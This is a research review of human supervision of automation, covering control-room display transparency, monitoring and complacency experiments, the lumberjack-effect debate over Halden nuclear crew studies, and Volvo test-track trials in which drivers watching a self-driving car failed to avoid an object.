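For screen A, the first step is simple arithmetic. The NRC's guidelines call a display ambiguous if it can be interpreted in more than one way, and they ask for a one-to-one relation between what appears on the screen and the state of the plant. A screen that shows a level of 50 percent can meet this standard for the process while remaining ambiguous about the controller. The first step is weaker for the many mimics that show how far each valve is open, since valve position is a rough guide to the controller's effort.

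The same ambiguity can arise when the "controller" is a person. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, describes a commuter aircraft that crashed while landing on Cape Cod in 1979. The first officer told the captain that the approach was too low, but the captain didn't respond. The captain, who was also president of the airline and had just hired him, hardly ever responded and often flew low. This time he was incapacitated, perhaps already dead from a heart attack. The first officer couldn't tell this from the captain's usual behaviour by his silence or the aircraft's height. Rank probably mattered too, so the crash doesn't isolate the effect of the ambiguity. In an earlier simulator study by United Airlines, captains feigned a subtle incapacitation during the approach, and a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground. The other crew member took between 30 seconds and four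 minutes to recognise and correct the problem.

One objection to the second step is that operators can check the flow meter, the pump or the floor when the level is uninformative. Norman describes two aviation cases that closely resemble the tank. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power from its outer right engine. The autopilot compensated until it reached its limit, and the aircraft then rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it. In the other case, which a captain reported in 1987, an autopilot was compensating for a fuel leak that had left one wing lighter than the other. Both autopilots worked by turning the same control wheel that the pilots use, so their corrections were visible.

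In the first case, nobody noticed the control wheel until it was too late. In the second, the flight engineer noticed that the fuel in one tank was dropping although he was feeding all three engines from another. He didn't know why, but he mentioned it, and the captain sent him to look at the wing. The captain saw that the wheel was turned to the right only after sending him. When the crew disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft began to roll.

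Crews can therefore infer what a display leaves out, and in the second case doing so probably saved the aircraft. But that inference depended on a stray discrepancy and a crew in the habit of talking, and two pilots missed the more direct evidence in front of them. Norman concluded that the feedback was available but that the crews had not attended to it properly. The cases complicate the argument from opacity because they are as much about attention as about missing information. We also cannot tell from either case whose job the pilots believed it was to notice a turning wheel.

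Norman proposed that automation should behave more like a colleague. He suggested that a first officer flying by hand would have remarked, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more". Screen B would give operators much the same information about the tank, but only if they looked at it.

Training is the other way to compensate for an opaque display. O'Hara and colleagues think operators' understanding of automation will come largely from training and experience, with displays reinforcing it. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) provides some experimental support for explaining automation in advance. Participants used an imperfect decision aid to avoid collisions in a simplified ship simulation. They followed the aid more, and performed better, when the instructions explained which features of the task it used. The result applies only loosely to the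 tank, because following good advice is a different skill from noticing that a machine has reached its limit.

Training can teach an operator that the supply is limited to 140 litres a minute and that the controller won't alert her at that limit, but not that the inflow is 138 today. It can also directly correct her beliefs about what she is responsible for. If an instructor tells her "the level is yours to watch, even in automatic" before she sees a screen, an opaque display need not lead her to a false belief about who watches the level.

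Different false beliefs about the automation need different information to correct them, which the third step does not take into account. An inflow of 138 against a limit of 140 contradicts the belief that the controller will cope, but not the belief that the tank is somebody else's job. To correct the second belief, the screen would have to show who must act and when. O'Hara and colleagues include responsibilities among the things a display should make clear, along with goals, status, progress, processes and difficulties.

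Opacity can also preserve unwarranted distrust. An operator who wrongly thinks the controller is useless will find nothing on screen A to contradict her either, and she may waste hours checking it. Opacity therefore better explains why false beliefs persist than where they come from.

### Seeing into automation and seeing through it

Engineers use "transparency" in two opposite senses, which Skraaning and colleagues call seeing-into and seeing-through. In human factors, automation is transparent if the operator can see into it, including its responsibilities, capabilities, goals, activities and effects. In fields such as remote operation and computer networking, a technology is transparent if it works so smoothly that people see through it and feel as if they are dealing with the task directly. For example, someone steering a robot arm from another room would call the link transparent if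 she could forget it was there. To avoid confusion, Skraaning and colleagues prefer to call the first sense "apparency", a word that Sheridan and Verplank introduced in 1978.

Skraaning and colleagues give electronic stability control as an example of automation that can reasonably run unseen. It silently compensates when a car loses traction during braking or steering, and it saves thousands of lives a year. They see little technical reason to show drivers how it works. The earlier rule for when a check is worthwhile leads to the same conclusion. A skid is over in moments, so a driver who looked at a display would have almost no chance of catching a failure in time, and looking would take her eyes off the road. The tank's leak, by contrast, takes hours, and a single look at the inflow could prevent the loss.

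Hiding automation is safe only if the designers are right that nobody will need to intervene. On the Boeing 737 MAX they were wrong, and two crews fought a function they could not see. Skraaning and colleagues treat the accidents as a caution but do not reject hidden automation in general. They leave open whether designers could use any general features of a problem to decide whether to hide or show automation.

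Showing everything also has drawbacks. If a plant had 300 controllers, displaying all six missing items for each would add 1,800 pieces of information to the control room. According to the NRC, a control room may already have hundreds or thousands of display pages. Skraaning and colleagues expect that a radical seeing-into approach would almost certainly overload operators. DST Group, Australia's defence research organisation, found in a review that some transparency seemed to improve operators' performance but too much could reduce it. The effect may also depend on the kind of automation. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) found that transparency had benefits for automation of individual components but not for automation that carries out whole procedures.

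One compromise is what Skraaning and colleagues call a translucent box, which gives operators a useful but limited view of the automation. They found no established method for designing one. A simple version would alert operators only when something unusual happened. Bainbridge proposed that automatic systems should monitor for unusual movements in the plant's variables and fail obviously rather than gracefully. In the leak example, an alert set to sound when the spare inflow drops to 20 litres a minute would sound at hour two, but it would also sound whenever the plant drew 120 litres a minute for ordinary reasons, and operators might soon learn to ignore it. Norman blamed this kind of single-threshold alarm for much of the trouble with existing equipment.

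A display can also combine several readings in one shape. The NRC describes displays that plot each reading as a corner of a polygon, which is regular when conditions are normal and lopsided when they are not. It recommends drawing the normal shape alongside for comparison, especially when a fault develops slowly. A polygon with corners for level, inflow, demand and spare capacity would begin to distort within the first hours of the leak, while the level was still at 50 percent, and the operator could see the change without reading four numbers.

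## Monitoring experiments, from student laboratories to control rooms

A better display helps only if the supervisor looks at it and takes in what it shows. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tested how well people do this, mostly with students at a computer and occasionally with professional crews in a full-scope simulator, a replica control room driven by a model of the whole plant. Students tend to miss more when automation does more, but nuclear crews mostly haven't, and researchers have argued for years about why. In these experiments, researchers measured what people detected, opened or rated, but seldom asked whose job people thought a task was, so the evidence about belief is mostly indirect.

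### Flying, fuel and a fallible monitor

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments in which 40 people completed four half-hour sessions of a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. They steered by hand to stay on a target and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the participants had to catch those themselves.

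For some people, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at spotting the malfunctions it missed than people with the changing one. Parasuraman and colleagues called this the first empirical evidence of how complacency affects performance.

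Good automation alone does not seem to explain why people become careless, because the constant condition also included people whose routine was constantly poor. Someone who weighed the effort of checking against the chance of a miss would have checked a poor routine often. Steady performance, whether good or poor, seems to matter in its own right, which fits the idea that people check to reduce uncertainty. When a routine's performance changes every ten minutes, their expectations never settle.

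When monitoring was their only task, participants caught the routine's misses very efficiently, whether the routine was constant or changing. This is good evidence for the attention account. If participants had missed malfunctions because they thought the routine was responsible for them, removing the steering and fuel tasks should not have fixed the problem.

A participant with three tasks, one of them automated, may reasonably conclude that the experimenter wants her to fly and leave the gauges to the machine. She could hardly think so if watching the gauges were her only task, because she would then have no reason to be there. Removing the other tasks therefore frees attention and also makes it obvious that monitoring is the participant's job. To separate these two effects, an experimenter would have to keep all three tasks and vary only what participants are told about who is responsible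 for a missed malfunction.

### What students opened before they accepted a diagnosis

Manzey and colleagues used a simulated life-support system that hides its readings until someone clicks on them, so the researchers could tell whether a person had looked, which a missed malfunction alone doesn't show. In their first experiment, 56 engineering students trained for four and a half hours in one session and took the test in another. A quarter of them worked without help. The others had one of three aids. The first diagnosed each fault, the second also listed the necessary repairs, and the third carried out the repairs once the student had confirmed its plan. The researchers told everyone with an aid that it was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

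While the aid was working properly, students opened 93.5 percent of the readings they needed to verify its diagnoses, and this figure didn't fall significantly with time. They cut back only on readings that were relevant but not necessary, which looks more like learning to check efficiently than like neglect. They also checked less thoroughly when checking took more work. They completed 97.6 percent of the necessary steps for faults that two readings could confirm, but 91.1 percent for the hardest faults, which also required them to operate a control and see what happened. Most of the shortfall came from students with the most automated aid, who tended to open the readings but skip the control actions.

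When the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 students using it accepted the diagnosis. Without an aid, 13 of 14 students diagnosed the same fault correctly. The number of students misled did not vary significantly with how much the aid did.

Seven of the 18 had skipped a necessary check. The other 11 had opened every reading that contradicted the aid but still followed the aid. In earlier studies with the same task, by contrast, most people who went wrong had checked too little. Manzey and colleagues also measured how long students spent on each reading. Those who caught the error slowed down when they reached the contradictory evidence, while those who missed it moved on as quickly as they had when the aid was right. Someone who noticed the contradiction and chose to defer to the aid would probably have slowed down too, so most of these students seem to have looked without taking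 in what they saw.

The participants fall outside the failure defined at the start because they didn't understand the situation. The experiment also provides limited evidence about responsibility, since the researchers had warned them plainly that checking was their job. Their mistakes show how checking goes wrong when people have been told to do it. Operators in a control room where nobody has settled who is responsible for checking could make a different kind of mistake, or many more mistakes.

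An earlier experiment by Lorenz and others, which Manzey and colleagues describe, comes closer to the question. It compared an aid that recommended repairs with one that carried them out unless the operator vetoed them. Operators with the veto spent more time cross-checking the diagnoses and coped better when the automation later broke down completely. Perhaps the veto made it clear that nobody else would stop a mistake. But the veto came with a fixed time limit, and Manzey and colleagues warn that differences in time pressure and strong practice effects make the result hard to interpret.

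### The lumberjack effect

When a machine takes over more of a job, its supervisor should perform better while the machine works and worse when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. The height stands for the degree of automation, which rises when the machine goes beyond gathering information to analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and also when it does more of the work at any of these stages.

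Their evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, including the one with the life-support system. Few of the experiments had reported effect sizes, so the analysis used ranks. It ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and again by result, counting any difference that wasn't statistically significant as a tie. It then scored how well the two rankings agreed, from 1 (every step up in automation brought a better result) to −1 (every step brought a worse one). The average score was 0.51 for routine performance (16 experiments), −0.34 for performance after the automation broke down (nine experiments) and −0.29 for situation awareness (eleven experiments). The trade-off was steepest where the automation went from analysing information to choosing actions, although few experiments both included that change and measured performance after a breakdown.

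Ranks are crude because they count a significant delay of two seconds the same as one of two minutes, and a small experiment is likely to record a tie whether or not there is a real difference. The average for situation awareness also hides much disagreement, since four of the eleven experiments found no effect and two found an improvement. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, calls the effect on situation awareness weak and adds that the correlation doesn't show that lost awareness caused the poor recovery.

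He also describes an experiment in which participants moved a simulated robotic arm past obstacles by steering it themselves, by steering along an orange guidance line, or by letting an autopilot follow the line. Each increase in automation made routine work faster or more accurate. The automation worked faultlessly for six runs. On the seventh, the system received wrong coordinates, so the line led the arm into a table, and the proximity warning also failed. People using the autopilot did worst on that run, while those using the guidance line did only slightly worse than people with no automation. A computer model of where people look predicted the drop in performance fairly accurately, which suggests that attention explains it.

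But part of the loss may need no psychological explanation. If a person steering along the line stops paying attention, she presumably stops steering and the arm stops moving, whereas under autopilot the arm keeps going and hits the table. Two people can be equally inattentive, or hold the same belief about whose job it is to watch for the table, and the one with more automation will still have more accidents. A designer can therefore use the lumberjack effect to recognize that a system is risky, but may not learn from it what the system's supervisors are thinking.

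### Professionals and the missing fall

Jamieson and Skraaning report in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that all but four of the 18 experiments tested students, and that those four showed little sign of the lumberjack effect. The table lists those four alongside two experiments from the Halden programme in which automation helped people carry out plant procedures. Each entry gives the effect of a higher degree of automation.

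| Participants | Routine performance | Recovery from failure | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel routing drones, which was not their own specialty | Worse | Not tallied | No effect |
| Military personnel scheduling drones in a futuristic scenario | No effect | Not tallied | No effect |
| Air traffic controllers | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Airline pilots | Better | Not tallied | Not tallied |
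| First procedure experiment, mostly engineers | Better | No effect | No effect |
| Second procedure experiment, licensed nuclear crews | Not measured | No effect | Better |

The gaps in the pilots' row are misleading. In that experiment, Sarter and Schroeder gave pilots an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. According to Manzey and colleagues' summary, when the aid was wrong, pilots did worse than they would have done with no aid, mainly because they followed its advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The drop was larger with an aid that recommended actions than with one that only identified where the ice was. This result doesn't appear in the recovery column because the meta-analysis counted recovery only where the automation had broken down completely, but it is what the lumberjack effect predicts, and it comes from professionals in a full-scope simulator.

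The first procedure experiment took place in 2002 on a simulator belonging to the French utility EDF. A computerised procedure system led operators through their instructions at one of three degrees of automation. Routine work became more efficient as the degree rose, but recovery from failures, situation awareness and workload didn't change. Jamieson and Skraaning give several possible reasons for the missing effects. Most participants were engineers rather than licensed operators (although Jamieson and Skraaning's own summary table lists them as licensed), participants worked alone instead of in crews, and they were free not to use the procedure system. If each participant worked at all three degrees, the reported statistics imply that there were only six of them, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

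*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* is the more serious challenge. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) is Jamieson and Skraaning's paper on the second experiment, in which eight licensed crews of three used a procedure system at Halden. Each crew worked by hand and at three degrees of automation, in scenarios with three phases:

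- The crew spent about half an hour testing the plant's pressure relief system, opening and closing 16 pilot valves. One pilot valve failed and left a relief valve stuck open. The remedy was to close a separate block valve.
- A disturbance such as a leak or a pump trip brought the relief system into use. The crew had to close the block valve quickly to prevent a rapid fall in temperature and a loss of coolant.
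- The reactor shut down automatically, which opened the stuck valve's line again, and the crew had to close it off once more.

More automation made no significant difference to how fast or how well crews dealt with the stuck valve. Situation awareness scores rose with automation, and the trend accounted for about 30 percent of their variation. But at higher levels of automation, operators reported poorer cooperation with it and more difficulty keeping track of what the plant and the automation were doing.

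To find crews who had fallen out of the loop, researchers in the 2009 Halden study of automated plant start-up searched for unusually poor scores on situation awareness and task performance, and consulted video, simulator logs and debriefing interviews. During the runs, a process expert pressed one button when a crew seemed to have lost track and another when it had caught up. This screening produced the 17 probable instances that experts later reviewed, or about one in eight, against 127 cases in the loop. The researchers concluded that the expected losses of performance were absent overall, but crews may still have lost track for a while in some of the 17 cases. The study also examined only highly automated operation, so it does not show how often crews lose track when they do more of the work themselves.

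Another Halden study raises the question of whether anyone can measure the degree of automation in a real plant. In 1998, two process experts and a nuclear engineer sorted six realistic scenarios by how automated they were. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to confirm the sorting from records of what the controllers, protections and automatic programs had done, how long they had been active and how often operators had replaced them. They could get almost any classification of a scenario, depending on the formula they used. According to a US government and industry working group that Jamieson and Skraaning cite, several airlines abandoned rigid definitions of levels of automation because pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in ways that can't be ranked from least to most automated.

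### Whether the automation failed

Wickens and colleagues replied in 2020 that the licensed crews had never faced an automation failure. The valve had failed, but the procedure system had worked as designed. An aid that helps people handle faults and doesn't itself fail might well improve their performance, so finding no harm would be unsurprising. A proper test would have removed the aid without warning or made it recommend a wrong step.

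Skraaning and Jamieson think this definition is too narrow. *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, a commentary, summarises their position and tries to extend it. Their view seems right for supervisors in general. The tank's controller also worked as designed while the tank leaked, but an operator who relied on it to control the level would still have been in trouble.

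But the tank leaked silently, whereas the stuck valve in the Halden scenarios stopped the automation from going on to the next step, which gave crews a reason to investigate. Crews also met a stuck valve in every scenario, though some still never found the block valve and others found it late. The experiment therefore mostly tested how well crews handle a fault once its effects are noticeable. It is much weaker evidence of whether they would look for a fault while everything seemed to be running normally.

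To measure situation awareness, the researchers asked operators after each scenario to rate how important various plant readings had been, and compared their ratings with those of process experts. Wickens and colleagues object that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open, so the supervisor in the tank example could correctly rate the valve opening as very important without having looked at it all shift. The Halden researchers asked afterwards because stopping a simulation to quiz the crew disrupts the work. Jamieson and Skraaning also object to a double standard, since the meta-analysis accepted indirect measures of situation awareness, including errors that people made with the automation. This is a fair criticism of the meta-analysis, but it doesn't make their own measure any better.

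The sample of eight crews was also small. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), their response to Wickens and colleagues, Jamieson and Skraaning added comparable data from two more scenarios and again found no significant effect on response time (*p* = 0.78) or task performance (*p* = 0.70). They put the statistical power of this larger analysis, its chance of detecting a real effect, at 94 percent. That figure assumes an effect of a certain size, so the analysis could still have missed a smaller one. But it does make it unlikely that the original study missed a large loss of performance.

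Wickens and colleagues also objected that the experiment didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't show whether automation had brought the benefit that is supposed to accompany worse performance when automation fails. In their view, Jamieson and Skraaning had also given too little weight to the operators' own reports of difficulty, which agreed with the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that such ratings could reflect unfamiliar equipment or a dislike of automation. Either explanation is possible, and the performance data can't show which is right.

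Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures for nuclear plants and found that more automation improved performance and reduced workload but lowered situation awareness, the opposite of the Halden result. In an experiment Wickens describes, 48 people who had worked in air traffic control used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. The aid was faultless for several blocks of traffic, then directed one aircraft into the path of another. Despite their experience, their performance dropped sharply at that first failure, though much less for those who had an extra display of the aircraft's altitudes.

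Nobody has shown that licensed nuclear crews recover worse from faults when they have more automation, and the best test so far used a fault that was easy to notice. Wickens and colleagues call the question open, which seems fair. Jamieson and Skraaning have good reason to warn designers against applying results from students directly to control rooms. But evidence from eight crews and a stuck valve is too limited to support their stronger claim that the lumberjack model has little to offer those designers.

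### What operators say afterwards

Performance scores can't show why a crew left something alone, so an obvious remedy is to ask them. The most telling answer would come from an operator who could describe what the plant had been doing, had seen the trouble coming, and said the controller was handling it. Published simulator debriefings with answers like this are hard to find. The 2009 Halden study interviewed its crews, but as one of several ways to identify people who had lost track of the plant, which doesn't describe an operator who knowingly leaves a problem to a controller.

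*A Conceptual Model for Analysis of Automation Usability Problems in Control Room* (Andersson, 2010) is the closest work on turbine operators. Andersson studied operators from the Swedish nuclear plants Ringhals and Oskarshamn during simulator training and ordinary shifts, and interviewed them about an automatic system that runs the turbine. They could start the turbine by hand, let the system do it one step at a time, or let it run the whole sequence. Andersson used the results to analyse how operators fall out of the loop and lose their manual skills, and traced the first problem to a gap between what operators know and what the control system is doing. This gap in understanding could arise because an operator believes the automation is taking care of the sequence, or equally because the screen doesn't show her enough.

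If an operator did say in a debriefing that "the controller had it", that would prove that at least one trained person can understand a plant and describe a subtask as the machine's job, a possibility for which some theories leave little room. But the answer wouldn't prove that the belief caused the lapse, because people explain their conduct after they know how things turned out, and "the controller had it" is a more comfortable explanation than "I forgot". The phrase is also ambiguous. The operator could mean that she expected the controller to cope, or that she thought the problem wasn't her responsibility even if the controller failed.

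Interviewers also need to question the crews who noticed the fault. Suppose four crews out of ten miss a fault, and all four say they thought the controller was handling it. If five of the six successful crews thought the same but checked anyway, the belief could explain very little of the difference between the two groups. If none of the six had thought so, the case that the belief contributed to the misses would be much stronger, and stronger still if the crews had stated it before the fault occurred.

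In the second procedure experiment, operators said that more automation made their work harder, but their measured performance didn't get worse. They may have noticed a real weakness and compensated with extra effort, or they may simply have disliked the system. Without a record of what each operator checked, their ratings are consistent with either explanation.

### Forty-two students or eight crews

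Student experiments are useful for studying uncommon lapses because they can include more participants. If one supervisor in ten would leave a failing subtask to the machine, the chance that none of 42 students does so in a single trial is about 1 percent. For eight crews, counting each as one supervisor, it is 43 percent. A study of eight crews could therefore easily miss a lapse that would be alarmingly common across an industry.

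Students also come without work habits or job descriptions. Their beliefs about who must watch the oxygen level come from the experimenter, who taught them a few hours earlier and can tell half of them something different to see whether they check less. Experiments with students can therefore test whether beliefs about responsibility can change what people do. They can't show which beliefs are common in control rooms, because the students have never taken over a plant at the start of a night shift or been told that a colleague looks after a particular valve.

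Licensed crews bring such beliefs with them, along with their training, procedures and ways of dividing the work. Only studies of these crews can show whether those factors offset the tendency to rely on dependable automation or strengthen it. But it is hard to observe that reliance in a simulator, because the crews expect something to go wrong.

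## Test-track experiments with drivers who saw the hazard

*Automation Expectation Mismatch*, by Trent Victor and five colleagues at Volvo Cars, reports trials in which drivers supervised a car that drove itself almost perfectly for half an hour, then had about three seconds to avoid an object in the road. These drivers had less reason than simulator crews to expect trouble, and far less time to react. In the two experiments where the car did not respond to the object, 21 of 76 drivers hit it while looking at it, although the researchers had told all of them to supervise the car and intervene when necessary.

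### Half an hour behind a lead car

The drivers were 106 Volvo employees, none of whom developed driving automation or worked as test drivers. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 on a rural test track near Gothenburg, with two staff members in the back. The XC90 followed a robot-controlled lead car at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic. It had what the industry calls Level 2 automation, which steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when needed, even if no warning sounds.

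Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, later timed the encounter from the video recordings. An object in the lane, either a car-shaped balloon or a full garbage bag, came into view about 11 seconds ahead, as the car passed over a crest and through a curve. The lead car then hid it for about five seconds before swerving out of the lane, which left the driver about three seconds, or 60 metres, from the object.

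Three seconds is enough time for an alert driver to stop, but not for one who waits to see what the automation will do. At 70 km/h a car covers 19.4 metres a second. Assuming it brakes at 8 metres per second squared on a dry road, it needs 19.4² / (2 × 8), or about 24 metres, to stop. That leaves the driver 36 metres, or 1.9 seconds, to start braking. A driver who waits two seconds for the automation to respond can no longer stop in time and has to steer around the object.

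### Better instructions and more reminders

In experiment 1, the researchers told 30 drivers that their car could drive itself the whole way, but asked them to supervise it anyway. Eleven looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time, including one who looked at the centre of the steering wheel for almost 40 seconds. Another driver was asleep when the balloon car appeared. Unlike in the other experiments, the car braked by itself, two seconds before it would have reached the balloon car, and only one driver had steered by then. Sixteen drivers neither intervened nor felt an urge to, most often because they trusted the car.

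The 16 drivers in experiment 2 read a two-page manual explaining that the car's sensors had limitations and that the driver remained responsible for safety. A staff member watched each driver's face on video and made the car display a reminder whenever the driver looked away for more than 3.4 seconds or spent 12 seconds looking mostly elsewhere. The reminders worked well, and nobody looked away for more than eight seconds.

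Halfway through the drive, the car drifted slowly into the next lane. Six of the 16 drivers did nothing, and the car steered itself back after 8 to 18 seconds. When the garbage bag appeared 15 minutes later, the car neither braked nor gave a warning, and five drivers ran into it. Victor and colleagues suggest that experience of one kind of failure may not prepare people for another, or that the drivers had regained their trust within 15 minutes. A simpler explanation for the drivers who did nothing during the drift may be that they had just seen the car correct its own mistake.

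In experiment 3, 60 drivers had half an hour of classroom training, usually between a day and two weeks before the drive. The training covered the driver's responsibilities and the car's limitations, including its failure to detect objects on the road. It explained that the driver has to brake for these objects or steer around them. Half of the drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel. If they let go, a message appeared after five seconds and a sound followed after ten. Sixteen of the 60 drivers crashed.

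| Experiment | Instructions | Reminders | Object | Drivers who hit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Two-page manual | Eyes on road | Garbage bag | 5 of 16 |
| 3 | Classroom training | Eyes on road | Balloon car | 3 of 15 |
| 3 | Classroom training | Eyes on road | Garbage bag | 4 of 15 |
| 3 | Classroom training | Eyes on road, hands on wheel | Balloon car | 5 of 15 |
| 3 | Classroom training | Eyes on road, hands on wheel | Garbage bag | 4 of 15 |

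None of the differences between these groups is statistically significant. But the table doesn't show that instructions are useless, because it has no group of drivers who received minimal instructions and whose car failed to brake. Experiment 1 can't provide that comparison, because its car braked two seconds before reaching the object, whereas drivers in experiment 3 typically began to steer only 1.3 to 1.6 seconds before. We therefore can't tell whether most of the drivers in experiment 1 would have acted in time. The trials do show that more than a quarter of drivers hit an object of a kind they had recently learned the car would not detect.

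### What the drivers expected

After the drive, the researchers asked people why they had or hadn't intervened. One driver who hit the garbage bag had been about to steer but "thought the car would steer away from the bag". Others said they trusted the car. Eleven of the 16 drivers who crashed in experiment 3 said they had realised too late that they needed to act.

Several drivers trusted the car because it had driven so smoothly for half an hour, which seems to have influenced them more than their half hour of classroom instruction. One pointed out that the car had been braking for the lead car all along. It had, but slowing down behind a moving car is a different task from detecting a stationary object. In Lee and See's terms, the driver's trust lacked specificity, because the driver extended it from a function that worked to one the car didn't have.

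Victor and colleagues call this an expectation mismatch, a gap between what a person expects the automation to do and what it will do. According to Pipkorn and colleagues, a 2018 analysis of the interviews by Gustavsson and others found that 95 percent of the drivers who crashed had expected the car to act. Judging how much this explains also requires the figure for the drivers who avoided the object. Pipkorn and colleagues report that 74 percent of them "did expect or were uncertain about" an intervention. They contrast these drivers with those who crashed, so a "not" may be missing before "expect". As printed, the sentence would mean that many of the drivers who avoided the object had much the same expectation as those who crashed.

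After the encounter, drivers rated from 1 to 7 how much they had trusted the car to handle it. Pipkorn and colleagues classed 46 of the 76 drivers as high-trust, and all 21 drivers who crashed were in this group. None of the 26 low-trust drivers or the four in between crashed. But 25 high-trust drivers avoided the object, so high trust alone can't explain the crashes.

Attention may be part of the answer. Among the high-trust drivers, those who crashed showed surprise later than those who didn't, although the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, examined how 54 of the drivers had behaved during the whole half-hour. Three patterns were associated with crashing:

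- looking at the road ahead relatively little
- keeping the gaze unusually concentrated on the centre of the road
- responding slowly to the attention reminders

The most common problem was looking at the road too little, which appeared in 70 percent of the drivers who crashed. Looking away and expecting the car to act probably made each other worse, because a driver who expects the car to act waits before steering, and has less time to wait after looking elsewhere.

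### Seeing the object and judging that one must act

The Volvo trials largely separated drivers' failure to act from failure to look. Researchers had mostly assumed that supervisors of automation fail because they don't look, but if a driver crashes while reading a text message, nobody can tell whether she would have acted had she seen the hazard. In the Volvo trials, reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road, and all but one of the 76 looked ahead continuously for the last two seconds. Under the hands-on-wheel rule, seven of the nine drivers who crashed were looking ahead and holding the wheel.

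The timing of their reactions is even better evidence. High-trust and low-trust drivers first showed surprise at about the same moment, typically seven to eight seconds before reaching the object. Low-trust drivers then began to steer 1.9 seconds before reaching it, and high-trust drivers 1.1 seconds before. High-trust drivers apparently noticed something just as early but acted 0.8 seconds later, in which time a car at 70 km/h travels about 16 metres. Drawing on predictive processing theory, Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that high-trust drivers were waiting for the car to respond, so they let the object grow larger in the windscreen before acting.

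Ten of the 21 drivers who crashed said they hadn't seen the object before the lead car swerved, though their eyes were on the road when it first came into view. In experiment 3, six of the 16 drivers who crashed glanced away in the last five seconds, compared with three of the 44 who didn't crash. "Eyes on the object" therefore describes the final two seconds better than the whole approach. Victor and colleagues acknowledge that people can look at something without perceiving it, but they think their drivers mostly perceived the object and wrongly predicted what would happen.

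A wrong prediction about the car doesn't obviously explain some of the crashes. Three of the drivers who crashed in experiment 3 said they had realised early on that they had to intervene. They may have steered badly or misremembered.

It is also unclear whether the drivers had a false responsibility belief, as in the failure defined at the start, or only a false forecast. "I thought the car would steer" is a forecast, which a driver can make while fully accepting that she is to blame if the car doesn't steer. Victor and colleagues compare the situation to two players who each leave a ball to the other, which is closer to a misunderstanding about whose job it is. Some of the drivers who hit the bag in experiment 2 said they were unsure how to act as supervisors. Two of the five had decided not to intervene, and come closest to the supervisor who sees the valve creeping open and leaves it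 to the controller. For most of the others, the evidence points to a wrong forecast that they had no time to correct.

The main difference from the tank example is how much time there is to correct the mistake. An operator who wrongly expects the controller to open a second supply can wait an hour, see that it hasn't, and still save the tank, whereas a driver who makes the same mistake can't correct it after two seconds. The trials therefore show that people who are watching can wait too long for automation to act, but not that they would keep waiting if they had more time.

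### Reasons for caution

The drivers rated their trust after the event, when they knew how it had ended. A driver who has just swerved around a bag that the car ignored is unlikely to say she trusted the car completely to handle it. A driver who has just hit the bag needs an explanation, and it is fairly comfortable to say that she trusted her employer's product. This could have produced at least part of the sharp division between high-trust drivers who crashed and low-trust drivers who didn't. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat this link as an association, not proof of a cause. Asking drivers just before the encounter what the car would do about an object in the lane would have been better, although the question itself would have alerted them.

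Some drivers may also have seen no great need to avoid the object. A few said that this was a controlled test and that hitting the target probably wouldn't have been dangerous. Drivers hit the balloon car about as often as the bag, but this doesn't rule out the bag's harmless appearance as an explanation, because drivers reacted differently to the two objects. In experiment 3, eight drivers hit each object. At least seven of those who hit the balloon car had steered, but too late, whereas five of those who hit the bag never steered. The balloon car therefore gives clearer evidence of drivers misjudging what the automation would do, since some of those who hit the bag may have judged correctly that hitting it didn't matter much.

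The setting probably encouraged reliance on the car too. The track had no other traffic, and an employee with two colleagues in the back seat could reasonably assume that they wouldn't let her be harmed. The researchers had also told participants that the purpose was to evaluate their experience of "autonomous driving", which partly conflicts with an instruction to supervise continuously. Volvo employees might trust a Volvo more than other people would, or they might know more about its limits, so it is hard to say which way their employment biased the results.

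Also, no one drove the same route manually. A driver who is following another car closely may hit a bag that suddenly appears in the lane even without automation. For these reasons, the 28 percent crash rate is not an estimate of the rate on public roads. The interviews and the timing of the drivers' reactions are more useful.

### Hands on the wheel

Regulators often require drivers to hold the wheel, partly because they assume that a driver touching the controls will respond sooner. In experiment 3, the rule made no measurable difference. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to hold the wheel crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who did not have to, and the two groups steered at about the same time. With so few drivers, though, the crash figures are consistent with the rule preventing about 16 crashes in every 100 such encounters or causing nearly 30 more.

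Holding the wheel seems to matter more when the steering goes wrong. In a paper for a British ergonomics conference, Hussain, Large and Harvey (2025) studied drivers whose car began to drift out of its lane without warning. Drivers with their hands on the wheel first steered after 3.7 seconds on average, compared with 8.5 seconds for those with their hands off. All the hands-on drivers responded before the car crossed the lane boundary.

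Moving one's hands to a steering wheel takes far less than five seconds, so the hands-on drivers probably noticed the drift sooner, perhaps by feeling it. If so, the two findings are compatible, because a driver can feel the car steering wrongly but can't feel whether it has detected a bag 60 metres ahead.

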